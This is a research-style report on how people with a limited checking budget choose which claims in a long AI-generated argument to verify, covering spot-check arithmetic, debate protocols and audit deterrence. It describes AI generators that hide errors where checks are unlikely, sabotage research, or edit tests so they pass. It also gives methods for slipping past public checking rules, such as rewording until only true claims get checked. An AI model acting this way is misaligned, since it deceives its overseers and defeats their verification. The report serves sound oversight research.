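# Choosing which claims in a long AI argument to check under a limited verification budget

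## What is being chosen, and what would count as a guarantee?

AI systems can now write arguments too long for the people who rely on them to check in full. The argument may be a mathematical proof, a contract, a change to a large program or a research paper. It may contain hundreds of statements, while the person deciding whether to accept the conclusion has time to verify ten. That person needs a way to choose the ten, and the choice matters most when the system has placed its errors where checks are unlikely. Research on this problem belongs mainly to *scalable oversight*, the study of how people with limited time and skill can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Much of the mathematics comes from an older field, the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

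A *claim* here means one statement in an argument that a person can check on its own. The *generator* is the AI system that produces the argument. The *checker* is the person, with or without software tools, who verifies some of the claims and then accepts or rejects the conclusion. The *budget*, k, is how many of the argument's n claims the checker can verify. A *selection rule* is any method for choosing which claims to verify, whether a procedure written in advance or an expert's sense of what looks wrong.

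### Scarce attention and two kinds of error

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. One mathematician looked up the paper on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible, a colleague recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At that point, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For those results, a human reader only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended one. People had to read the rest, and the mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians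 have mixed feelings* that results may come faster than people can review them.

Outside mathematics there is usually no Lean version to fall back on. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a model that learns to write long legal contracts. Only human judgement can settle whether a passage is correct, so someone would have to read the whole contract carefully to produce a single training label. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts human time among the most expensive resources in oversight, and measures the work of a review by how many bits of the record the judge has to inspect.

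A sign error is an honest mistake, and the generator gains nothing from its location. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a worse case, in which an AI agent doing research inside an AI company sabotages that research by producing false results. A generator is *strategic* when it knows the selection rule and places its errors to escape it. Training can push a system in that direction without anything that resembles a plan. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI coding systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. Even someone who doubts that a given model is strategic has reason to want a rule that would hold up if it were, because a rule fitted to honest mistakes depends on a pattern that a strategic generator can change.

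### Two worked arguments

A list of claims is not yet an argument. There must also be a rule that fixes which combinations of true claims are enough for the conclusion. Li and colleagues call this rule an aggregator, and they assume that all parties agree on it before any checking starts. Their simplest aggregator is the logical AND, under which every claim must be true. Their other main example comes from social science: a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the area support it. The two worked arguments below build on these aggregators. In both, the conclusion is true exactly when the aggregator returns "yes" for the real truth values of the claims. (In ordinary life a bad proof may have a true conclusion; that complication stays out of the arithmetic.)

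The *chain example* is an argument with 200 claims, such as a long derivation in which each step uses the one before. The generator asserts all 200 claims, and a single false one makes the conclusion false. The checker has a budget of 10 claims, so it leaves 190 unread.

The *redundant example* has 100 claims, made up of claim A and 99 supporting claims. Claim A must be true, and so must a majority of the supporting claims, or at least 50. The generator asserts A and 66 of the supporting claims, and gives up the other 33. Suppose each supporting claim states that a particular published paper is sound and backs the statistical assumption, and A states that the project makes the same assumption as those papers.

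This conclusion can be false in two ways. If A is true, then at most 49 supporting claims can be true, so at least 66 − 49 = 17 of the 66 that the generator asserts must be false. If A is false, the conclusion fails even if all 66 are true. A strategic generator can therefore choose between one error in a conspicuous place and at least 17 errors scattered among the papers. *Sensitivity*, written ρ, will measure how easily a few false claims can overturn a conclusion.

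*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), expects most practical computations to contain at least one point like Claim A, even though the example may look contrived. For instance, a system might restate a problem before offering many pieces of evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, the evidence is worthless. The agenda also warns that evidence from an AI can look independent when it all comes from one source. The count of seventeen would still be correct in that case, since it is only subtraction, but the majority rule may not be justified. If all 66 papers reuse one faulty data set, agreement among a majority of them is a poor reason to believe their conclusion, and someone has to notice the shared data before the sampling begins.

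### Ways of choosing

The plainest selection rule is a lottery. The checker draws k claims at random, usually with equal chances, and verifies whatever comes up.

Checking by estimated risk means scoring each claim by how likely it is to be wrong, or by how large the consequences would be if it were, and checking the highest-scoring claims first. A person or software can assign the scores.

The checker can also use a message from the generator to decide which claims to check. This message could be a summary, a map of the argument, or a statement of how confident the generator is in each step. Relying on it gives the generator some influence over which of its claims are checked.

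Under adversarial selection, a second AI system chooses the claim to check, and it gains if it shows that the conclusion is false. The checker can then use the whole budget on that claim.

Lastly, people choose by judgement. An experienced reader goes through the argument and checks what seems off, often without being able to explain how they chose.

Adversarial selection comes from *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the function through that input, and the attacker disputes a single step, a call to an outside library. The defender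 cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up one version number and can leave the rest of the program unread. A *crux* is a claim like this one, which the debaters dispute and whose falsity would change the verdict. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, properly motivated to debate, one of which is truthful, and that real systems may not meet these conditions.

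### Soundness and completeness

Two numbers describe how far a checking procedure can go wrong. *Soundness* is an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false conclusion, whatever the generator does. *Completeness* is a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true conclusion that is honestly argued. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give the standard form, which in the present vocabulary reads:

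- Soundness: for every generator and every false conclusion, Pr[accept] ≤ ε_s.
- Completeness: there is an honest generator such that, for every true conclusion, Pr[accept] ≥ 1 − ε_c.

Soundness must hold for every generator, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas completeness needs only one honest generator that succeeds. Either is trivial to get without the other, since a checker can reject everything to be sound or accept everything to be complete. Shu and colleagues require both error levels to be at most 1/3. This is enough in their setting because a computer can run independent repetitions until the soundness error is as small as desired. A person with ten checks cannot do this, since each repetition uses up some of the ten.

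More checking also lowers completeness, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true conclusion. Much of the theory of debate treats the person as a *human-judgement oracle*, which an algorithm can question but not look inside, and whose answers define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption that the person's answers define what is correct. Their human checker can misread a correct entry, and their honest language model can fail to answer a fair question. In their protocol, one failed check ends the review with a rejection, so each further check makes it harder for a false conclusion to be accepted but gives a true one another chance to be rejected. If the model always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly with probability 0.98, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true conclusion after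 ten checks is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

The soundness limit ε_s caps the probability that a false conclusion is accepted, given the random choice of claims to check and the results of those checks. It doesn't give the probability that an accepted conclusion is true, which also depends on how many of the submitted arguments have false conclusions. Suppose ε_s is 0.05 and 990 of 1,000 arguments have false conclusions. The limit still allows about 50 false conclusions to be accepted, along with at most 10 true ones.

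### One argument, or the average of many

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. Soundness, as defined above, is different because it holds for each false conclusion separately.

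In the chain example, two rules can have the same average detection rate even though only one has a per-argument guarantee. One rule always checks the first ten of the 200 claims, and the other checks ten chosen at random. If a single error falls at random among the claims, both rules find it one time in twenty. If the generator puts the error at claim 11, the random rule still finds it one time in twenty, but the fixed rule never does.

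Some results hold only on average. In prover-estimator debate, where the second model assigns probabilities to the first model's claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins on average over a distribution of questions. Li and colleagues later obtained a per-question guarantee for the same class of problems. Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on the stakes. Buhl and colleagues aim to bound the fraction of cases in which a system errs, and they restrict their argument to settings where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. That restriction seems right, because a system with an error rate of one in a hundred could be certain to accept one particular false argument in every hundred. The error rate doesn't identify that argument, so someone about to sign a contract needs a limit on error that applies to that contract.

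### The order of moves

The generator may have access to the selection rule. Amit and colleagues state their soundness guarantee for provers that have the verifier's full specification and unlimited computing power. This is the sensible standard, since a rule that many people use will not stay secret. However, the generator must not see the outcome of the draw in advance. The checker therefore adopts a rule first, the generator then writes its argument, and the draw takes place only once the argument can no longer be changed.

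Secrecy is also essential in a classic interactive proof that Shu and colleagues use as their example. A prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the names of its points, and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the prover can only guess, and is wrong half the time. A prover that had seen the secret pick would answer correctly every time, whether or not the networks differed. Similarly, in the chain example, a generator that knew the ten numbers beforehand would put its false claim among the other 190.

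The argument must also stay unchanged after the draw, or the generator could repair the claims selected for checking. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a language model presents as free of conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then draws requirements at random while keeping the schedule and the source records unchanged. Suppose a draw selects a speaker, Lee, who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The check fails regardless of the model's reply, because the recorded times overlap. If the model revises the schedule, a new review begins.

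Chen and colleagues use cryptography to check answers that the generator does not hand over in full. In one protocol, the generator first sends a short fingerprint of its entire list of answers. The verifier then names a few random positions, and the generator must reveal entries that match the fingerprint. The fingerprint prevents only a generator with limited computing power from changing its answers later, and the protocol's soundness proof has the same restriction.

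It also matters whether the checker adopts a rule before or after the generator commits to a strategy. In the chain example, any given generator can be caught with certainty by checking the claim where it put the error, but no single rule with ten checks catches every generator with certainty. Game theorists call a game in which one side commits and the other then responds a Stackelberg game. The soundness result for prover-estimator debate has this form, with the dishonest model committing first and the honest one choosing its reply. In the later protocol of Li and colleagues, one prescribed strategy works against all opponents. A checker who has to adopt a rule before seeing what the generator does needs this second kind of result.

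### What to ask of a selection rule

It matters who chooses the claims to check, because the chooser may have a stake in the choice. Random selection avoids this problem, but a generator with something to hide has an incentive to steer checks away from it, and an opposing debater rewarded for winning will name the claim most likely to win it the debate.

How well the generator can predict which claims will be checked also matters. It can calculate only each claim's odds of being checked if the checker uses a lottery, but if the checker uses a risk score, the generator may be able to run the same scoring software and identify exactly which ten claims the checker will read.

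The most easily overlooked requirement is what the checker must already know. Even an equal-chance lottery needs a complete list of the claims. In the schedule example, the organiser writes that list before the conversation starts, so the model's answers cannot change it. A generator that wrote the list could leave out the requirement that fails. The redundant example requires more knowledge, because a checker who does not know that A differs from the other 99 claims has no reason to treat it differently. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opposing debater must understand the argument's structure well enough to sample the claims on which the outcome depends, but does not need to know which claims are false.

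## How much can random spot-checking guarantee?

A lottery's chance of catching an error follows from counting alone, with no guess about where the generator is likely to go wrong.

### The chance of hitting a false claim

Suppose that m of the n claims are false and that the checker draws k different claims, with every set of k equally likely. It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all the false ones. The first draw lands on a true claim with probability (n − m)/n. If it does, n − 1 claims remain, of which n − m − 1 are true, so the second draw also misses with probability (n − m − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying over all k draws gives

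Pr[miss] = (n − m)/n × (n − m − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − m − k + 1)/(n − k + 1),

and the chance of catching at least one false claim is 1 − Pr[miss]. With a single false claim almost everything cancels, and the catch probability is simply k/n. In the chain example that is 10/200, or 5%.

| False claims among 200 | Chance that 10 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
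| 2 | 10% | 155 |
| 5 | 23% | 90 |
| 10 | 41% | 51 |
| 20 | 66% | 27 |

The lottery does fairly well against a careless generator that makes twenty mistakes: ten checks find at least one about two times in three, and 27 checks do so 95% of the time. A strategic generator would make only one mistake if one is enough, because each additional mistake raises the risk of discovery. For the same reason, the generator in the redundant example would lie about claim A instead of about seventeen papers. In the chain example, the worst case is a single error, so the lottery's soundness limit is 0.95.

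Giving some claims better odds of being checked than others does not improve the guarantee when all claims matter equally. The checker draws ten of the 200 claims, so their chances of being drawn always add up to ten. At least one claim therefore has a chance of 5% or less, and a generator with access to the odds can put its error there. Unequal odds help only when some claims matter more than others, as A does.

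The generator can also make the argument longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies what happens when true claims are added to a fixed number of false ones. For long arguments, the chance of a miss is roughly e^(−km/n), so the checker has to increase the budget in proportion to the length to keep the same protection. The paper tests this on artificial documents built from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset with labeled claims. Each unreliable document contained two false or unsupported claims, and a simulated checker drew five claims from it. When the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable ones that passed rose from 22% to 88%. This result was close to inevitable, because the labels acted as a perfect checker and a program made the draws. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how real AI-written documents go wrong.

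Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how much passing a spot-check raises the chance that an argument's conclusion is true. If half of all submitted arguments have false conclusions, that chance after a pass is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × Pr[miss]). For chain arguments in which every false conclusion rests on one false claim, ten successful checks raise it from 50% to only 51.3%. Reaching 80% when there are two false claims takes 5 checks in a document of 10 claims and 40 in a document of 80. They recommend that reviewers either scale their checking with the number of claims or limit the length of what they accept.

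### What the numbers depend on

The list of claims has to be complete, because even a checker who verifies all 200 will miss an error in an unstated assumption. The chance of catching an error also depends on how finely the argument is divided. A generator that supplies its own list could split the true steps into smaller ones until there are 1,000 claims, with the error still in just one of them. Ten checks would then catch it only 1% of the time. The checker should therefore divide the argument into claims by a method that the generator doesn't control.

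The generator must commit to the argument before the draw, and this is harder when later answers depend on earlier ones. Suppose an expert's reading of a definition in clause 2 of a contract affects whether clause 40 is correct. If the generator has not committed to a reading of clause 2, it can choose one after clause 40 is drawn, picking whichever makes clause 40 look right. Chen and colleagues found this gap in a first version of one of their protocols, where the generator could choose from many possible sets of earlier answers. They fixed this by making the generator send a short checksum of every layer of answers at the start and later prove that the answers it uses match.

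Each draw has to be independent of the earlier ones, as in the schedule protocol of Zhang and colleagues, where the organiser can draw the same requirement twice. Each draw then has at least a 1/n chance of exposing a false conclusion, whatever the model has answered so far. Over ten draws, the possibility of repeats only lowers the catch probability in the chain example from 5% to 4.9%, but it matters much more when the checker wants a strong guarantee. Reducing the risk of accepting a false conclusion to 5% would take 598 successful draws from a list of 200 claims, so the checker would do better to read the whole argument.

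All these figures assume that the checker makes no mistakes. A checker who recognises a false claim only 90% of the time catches a lone error with probability 4.5%, rather than 5%.

### When everyone can work out which claims will be checked

A private draw convinces only the person who made it, or someone who trusts that person. A public rule that computes from the finished argument which ten claims to verify would let every reader recheck the same ten, but the generator can run the same computation before it publishes. With twenty false claims in the chain, the rule misses all of them in a given version of the text with probability 34%. The generator can reword a harmless sentence and compute again until the rule selects only true claims, which takes about three attempts on average. With one false claim, the first attempt usually succeeds.

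That attack works on one simple kind of public rule. In November 2026, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, proved a much more general limit. They consider computations that put Q questions to an oracle, which can stand for human judgement or an outside database, and they ask whether a verifier can confirm the result while asking far fewer. They restrict attention to *robust* computations, in which a false result requires a sizeable fraction of the answers to be wrong. This is the case in which spot-checks should work best. Even so, no scheme that covers robust computations in general can have all of the following properties:

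- The generator sends a single message, and there is no further exchange.
- The verifier is public and deterministic. It has no secret and tosses no coins, so anyone can work out which answers it will check.
- The scheme may begin with some random public parameters, but these are much shorter than the input, and producing them involves no questions to the oracle.
- The verifier checks only a vanishing share of the Q answers as Q grows.
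- Honest generators succeed, and dishonest ones have only a negligible chance, even if they choose the input after seeing the parameters.

In the proof, the result for each input is the majority answer to Q yes-or-no questions. Goldwasser and Kalai start from an oracle that always answers yes, run the honest generator and the verifier, and note which ℓ answers the verifier reads. They keep those ℓ answers and change the others for that input to no. Everything the verifier reads is unchanged, so it still accepts, although the majority is now no.

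The oracle's answers have to be settled before anyone draws the public parameters, but which answers the verifier reads may depend on those parameters. Because the parameters are shorter than the input, Goldwasser and Kalai can give every possible parameter string its own input and prepare misleading answers for each one in advance. The cheating generator waits for the parameters and picks the matching input. Because the verifier may also read answers that belong to other inputs, Goldwasser and Kalai alter only a sparse random selection of inputs, which lowers the cheat's guaranteed chance of success to about 1/(4ℓ).

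For a verifier that makes sixteen checks, 1/(4ℓ) is about 1.6%. The theorem therefore rules out a public rule with *negligible* error, which in cryptography means error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size, but not a public rule that lets a false conclusion through 5% of the time. If the verifier instead drew its sixteen checks at random and in secret, the same cheat would escape with a probability below one in a trillion, because nearly all of the cheat's answers are wrong.

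The oracle in the proof was also constructed specifically for that proof, and nobody has suggested that human judgement follows such a pattern. A public rule might work for a particular source of answers, but showing this would require facts about that source.

The theorem leaves several approaches open. It does not rule out the plain lottery, because the checker tosses coins after the argument arrives. For a generator that sends only one message, Goldwasser and Kalai construct a scheme in which the verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. The number of checks grows with the desired level of security and with 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that must be wrong for the result to be false. They also show that public certificates are possible if the oracle digitally signs each answer. These certificates require neither robustness nor further questions to the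 oracle. Signing suits a database, which can answer with little computation. A person serving as the oracle must still answer every question the computation requires, so signatures let others reuse that work but don't reduce it.

### Detection and deterrence

A 5% chance of being caught can still deter a generator from cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let G be the generator's gain when the checker accepts a false conclusion, and let F be the penalty, on top of losing G, when the checker finds the error. If the probability of being caught is c, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − c)G − cF. This is negative only when F exceeds G(1 − c)/c, which is 19G for c = 5%.

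Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply the same reasoning to people who misreport their circumstances to obtain benefits or credit, when an agency announces its audit rates in advance. They count the forfeited gain as part of the penalty, so the total loss must exceed 20G. Their real examples show how high this threshold is. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the illicit turnover. Even the tenfold fine deters them only if the authorities catch more than 10% of cases. Virginia makes toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. The gain from evading a toll is so small that, at a 5% catch rate, the full fee is enough for tolls up to about $5.

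Training can impose penalties of this kind because the model makes many attempts, each followed by a reward that changes it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding condition, which is that the audit probability times the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the reward after being caught must exceed the extra reward from misbehaving. The model doesn't need to calculate anything, because "incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more or less likely.

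Their analysis also shows that larger penalties may not reduce misbehaviour. The auditor in their model is itself an AI system that learns from rewards, and it gains little by auditing a system that mostly behaves well. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, doubling the reward gap halves the rate of auditing and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. A checker who commits to a fixed number of random checks avoids this problem, as long as they keep to that number even after long runs without an error.

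In theory, a rare check with a large penalty deters as well as a frequent check with a small one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training a small language model against an imperfect automatic grader. They audited a random share of its responses with better graders and fined those that the first grader had overrated by too much. They varied the audit rate but kept the rate times the fine constant. With audits on 2% of responses and a fine of 50, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 67.2% of the time, hardly more than the 66.6% without any audits. With audits on 20% and a fine of 5, the figure was 71.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few heavily fined responses dominate the training updates in which they occur. The model had fewer than two billion parameters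 and the audits covered whole responses, so the numbers may not apply to larger systems or to human checks on single claims. But rare penalties can make training noisy in those settings too. If a model slips a false claim into one chain argument in a thousand and ten checks catch it 5% of the time, training penalises it about once in 20,000 arguments.

A person deciding whether to accept one contract from a model that is no longer in training can usually impose no penalty beyond rejection. Rejection only takes away G, so a generator with nothing better to offer still expects 0.95G from cheating. Admitting failure would be the better choice only if it earned more than 0.95G, which is nearly as much as a successful deception. Even a heavy penalty works only on generators whose behaviour responds to it. Soundness covers every generator, so the limit in the chain example stays at 0.95 however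 large the penalty is.

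## When does the structure of an argument make a few checks enough?

In the chain example, ten random checks are unlikely to find the error because one false claim among 200 is enough to overturn the conclusion. In the redundant example, a generator that leaves claim A true has to make false claims about at least 17 of its 66 papers, so a checker who opens one of the 66 at random finds a false claim about one time in four. Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read.

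### Sensitivity and its sampling weights

The generator marks each claim as true or false. A *sensitive block* is a set of claims for which reversing all the marks at once reverses the conclusion. In the chain example, each claim is a sensitive block on its own. In the redundant example, A is a sensitive block on its own, and so is any group of 17 of the 66 papers.

When the conclusion is false, the claims that the generator marked wrongly always form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes its "yes" to the true "no". The generator therefore chooses a block when it chooses where to lie. If it picks the block at random and tries to keep every claim unlikely to be a lie, the best it can do is keep each claim's probability of being a lie at or below 1/ρ. Here ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity*, called sensitivity in this report, and it is large when lies are easy to hide.

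Li and colleagues define ρ as the solution of a linear program, which optimises a sum under linear constraints. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B:

- Maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks.
- Every w_B is at least 0, and for each claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

The generator should choose each block with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, ρ. Each claim is then a lie with probability at most 1/ρ.

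Every linear program of this kind has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the checker's side, and gives each claim i a weight t_i:

- Minimise Σ t_i over all claims.
- Every t_i is at least 0, and the weights of the claims in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The checker draws claim i with probability t_i/ρ. The wrongly marked claims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1, and the checker draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

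No other odds give a better guarantee for a single check. If the generator picks its block with the probabilities above, the check catches it at most 1/ρ of the time on average, whatever odds the checker uses. So at least one block is caught with probability at most 1/ρ.

### From the chain to the redundant example

In the chain example, every claim is a sensitive block by itself, so every claim needs a weight of 1. Then ρ = 200 and each claim is equally likely to be checked, as in the plain lottery. For any argument whose n claims must all be true, ρ = n.

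For a majority vote, the sensitivity depends on the margin. Li and colleagues consider a generator that claims the support of two thirds of the papers in a field. If the majority in fact goes the other way, at least one sixth of all the papers must be wrongly marked. One sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so ρ = 4. With 99 papers the figure is slightly lower, since 17 of the 66 must be false and 66/17 is about 3.88. A narrow majority is much harder to check:

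| Papers the generator asserts, of 99 | Fewest false if the majority fails | ρ | Independent draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 149 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 5 |

With only 50 papers asserted, the checker would do better to read all 50.

The redundant example adds claim A. Since A is a sensitive block by itself, its weight must be 1. Any 17 of the 66 papers must have a total weight of at least 1, so each paper gets 1/17. The 33 papers that the generator conceded get no weight, because finding that one of them was sound could only help the conclusion. The total is 1 + 66/17, or about 4.88. The checker draws A with probability 1/4.88, or about 0.205, and each paper with probability about 0.012. Each check therefore has a 20.5% chance of exposing a lie about A, and the same chance of exposing a set of 17 lies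 about papers.

After 14 independent draws, the chance of catching a false conclusion passes 95%. With the budget of ten draws, it is about 90%. Checking ten of the 67 asserted claims, chosen uniformly at random, would catch a false A only 15% of the time.

The dual's odds are best for a single check, but repeating them wastes some effort because about three of 14 independent draws land on A, which needs checking only once. A checker who verifies A first and then samples papers reaches a 95% catch probability with about 12 checks, or 11 if no paper comes up twice. Ten checks, covering A and nine different papers, give a catch probability of 94%, so the soundness limit is about 0.06, compared with 0.95 for the chain.

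### When the claims are themselves too large

Whether a published paper is sound can be a research question of its own, too large for one check. Li and colleagues handle this by repeating the same step on smaller and smaller claims. Two AI systems take part, a generator and an opposing debater. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator splits the current claim into subclaims and marks each as true or false. Under the agreed aggregator, these marks must produce the answer it gave for the current claim, or it loses.
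2. The opponent computes ρ for these marks by solving the dual program. If ρ is above a limit that everyone knew beforehand, the generator loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent draws one subclaim with the dual's odds, and the generator must defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.

After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining claim, and the generator loses if it marked that claim wrongly. If the conclusion is false, the generator loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). Whenever the generator's current answer is wrong, its wrong marks among the subclaims form a sensitive block, so the draw hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ and the generator starts the next round with another wrong answer. This bound holds in every round whatever came before, so the generator cannot push its chance of losing below ρ^(−d) by adapting later subclaims to earlier draws.

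Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims with ρ = 4, and the splitting goes three levels deep. The full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run of the protocol uses one human check and catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching it. That is far fewer checks than reading every claim would take, but still far more than ten. Ten runs give at least about a 94% chance with one level of splitting, 48% with two and 15% with three.

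A generator with a true conclusion wins every run if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and keep the sensitivity under the limit at every step. The second condition excludes some true conclusions. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound, an honest generator must report a majority with ρ = 50 and loses under a limit of 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same limitation in prover-estimator debate, whose stability condition is equivalent to low sensitivity. Their protocol rejects a true conclusion if every argument for it is unstable. They expect training to reduce this problem, because a generator needs only one stable argument for its conclusion and loses on average when it picks an unstable one.

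### A lower limit on the number of checks

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the checker gets m human answers, its chance of accepting a true conclusion differs from its chance of accepting some false one by at most mρ^(−d). This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of claims, has an honest opponent's help, can exchange unlimited messages with the generator, and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

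The proof starts with a case in which the conclusion is true. The frequencies with which the checker asks about each bottom claim add up to at most m. By the earlier argument about the checker's odds, some sensitive block gets only a small share of these checks. Making every claim in that block false makes the conclusion false, but the checker gets the same answers as before until it asks about a claim in the block, which it rarely does.

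The remaining step is to find such a block in a deep tree. At the top level, some set of subclaims overturns the conclusion and gets at most 1/ρ of the attention. Each of those subclaims has its own neglected set, which gets at most 1/ρ of the attention that subclaim receives, and so on for d levels. Sensitivities therefore multiply across levels. In the three-level example, replacing one of the steps with ρ = 4 with a chain-like step with 200 subclaims would make the required number of runs 50 times larger.

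The bound is exact for a checker who always accepts a true chain argument, because with ten checks it allows at most 5%, which the plain lottery already achieves. The bound is looser for the redundant example, where it shows only that a 95% chance takes at least five checks.

The bound treats human judgement as a black box, so learning that claim 58 is true gives no information about claim 57. A real reader may notice at step 58 that something went wrong one step earlier. The bound also counts the opponent's questions to the person toward m and assumes the opponent has no other way to learn which claims are false. It would not apply to an opponent that could already recognise the false claim.

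### Why encoded proofs do not carry over

Theorems from the early 1990s seem to offer much more. The best known is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. It shows that a prover can rewrite any conventional mathematical proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the original was. If the chain example could be rewritten this way, a few checks would be enough.

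The rewriting spreads every error over the whole text. The prover treats the lines of the proof as values of a polynomial and writes down the polynomial's values at many more points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so changing one line of the proof changes almost every value in the encoded version. Reading a value at random is then likely to expose the change.

The verifier must also be able to test whether the encoded lines follow the rules of the proof. This is possible because logical operations can be written as arithmetic formulas. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual logical results when x and y are 0 or 1, and they can also be evaluated at all the other numbers that appear in the encoding.

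Human judgement has no such formula. A lawyer can say whether clause 40 of a contract is fair, but the encoded test would need the lawyer's verdict at a point between the clauses, where there is no text to read. In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can query an arbitrary black box. The theorems that depend on this encoding do not relativise. Chen and colleagues report that AISI's alignment team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

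The same difficulty arises in ordinary cryptography, although engineers there can redesign the function being checked, which nobody can do with a lawyer's judgement. Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved several impossibility results for probabilistic proofs about computations with black boxes. They take these results as evidence that efficient proofs about hash functions or digital signatures require designing those functions to suit the proof system.

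Chen and colleagues show that the verifier needs to ask the black box only one question if the black box's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. The generator commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the black box the question that the first polynomial gives there. If any of the committed answers are wrong, the reply will almost certainly differ from the second polynomial's value at that point. A standard method converts a database into this form. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

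### A single generator and a robust argument

Encoded proofs can still check the part of an argument that involves no human judgement. Once the generator has committed to a full list of answers, an ordinary computation determines whether the conclusion follows from them, and an encoded proof can verify this without anyone reading the list. People then only need to test whether the answers are right. The single-generator protocols of Chen and colleagues divide the work this way and need no opposing debater.

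A few checks are enough when an argument is *ε-robust*, meaning that a false conclusion requires wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions. If the verifier tests 2/ε random answers, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most e^(−2), or about 14%. In the version of the protocol that relies on cryptography, the number of human answers needed stays proportional to 1/ε even if later questions depend on earlier answers. The version that holds against a generator with unlimited computing power needs more human answers, and the number grows roughly in proportion to how many layers of dependence there are.

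Robustness is stricter than low sensitivity because it counts all answers equally. In the redundant example, a wrong answer about A is enough to reverse the conclusion, so the argument isn't robust to even a 1% change. The theorem therefore doesn't let a checker make fewer checks, although ρ is only 4.88. Li and colleagues point out that robustness is the special case of their condition in which all claims get the same weight.

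An argument can also look robust at each step but be fragile overall. In the three-level tree of majority votes, a generator needs 17 false subclaims at each level to change the conclusion. That is 17³, or 4,913, false claims at the bottom, about half of one percent of the total.

When a single generator produces an argument with no robustness, no general scheme lets the verifier ask far fewer questions than the computation itself does, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. Goldwasser and Kalai explain that this holds even if the parties can interact and the generator has limited computing power. A dishonest generator can carry out the whole computation correctly, except that it pretends one answer was different. Every later step is consistent with the false answer, so the verifier can find the lie only by asking the same question again.

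### Rewinding the generator

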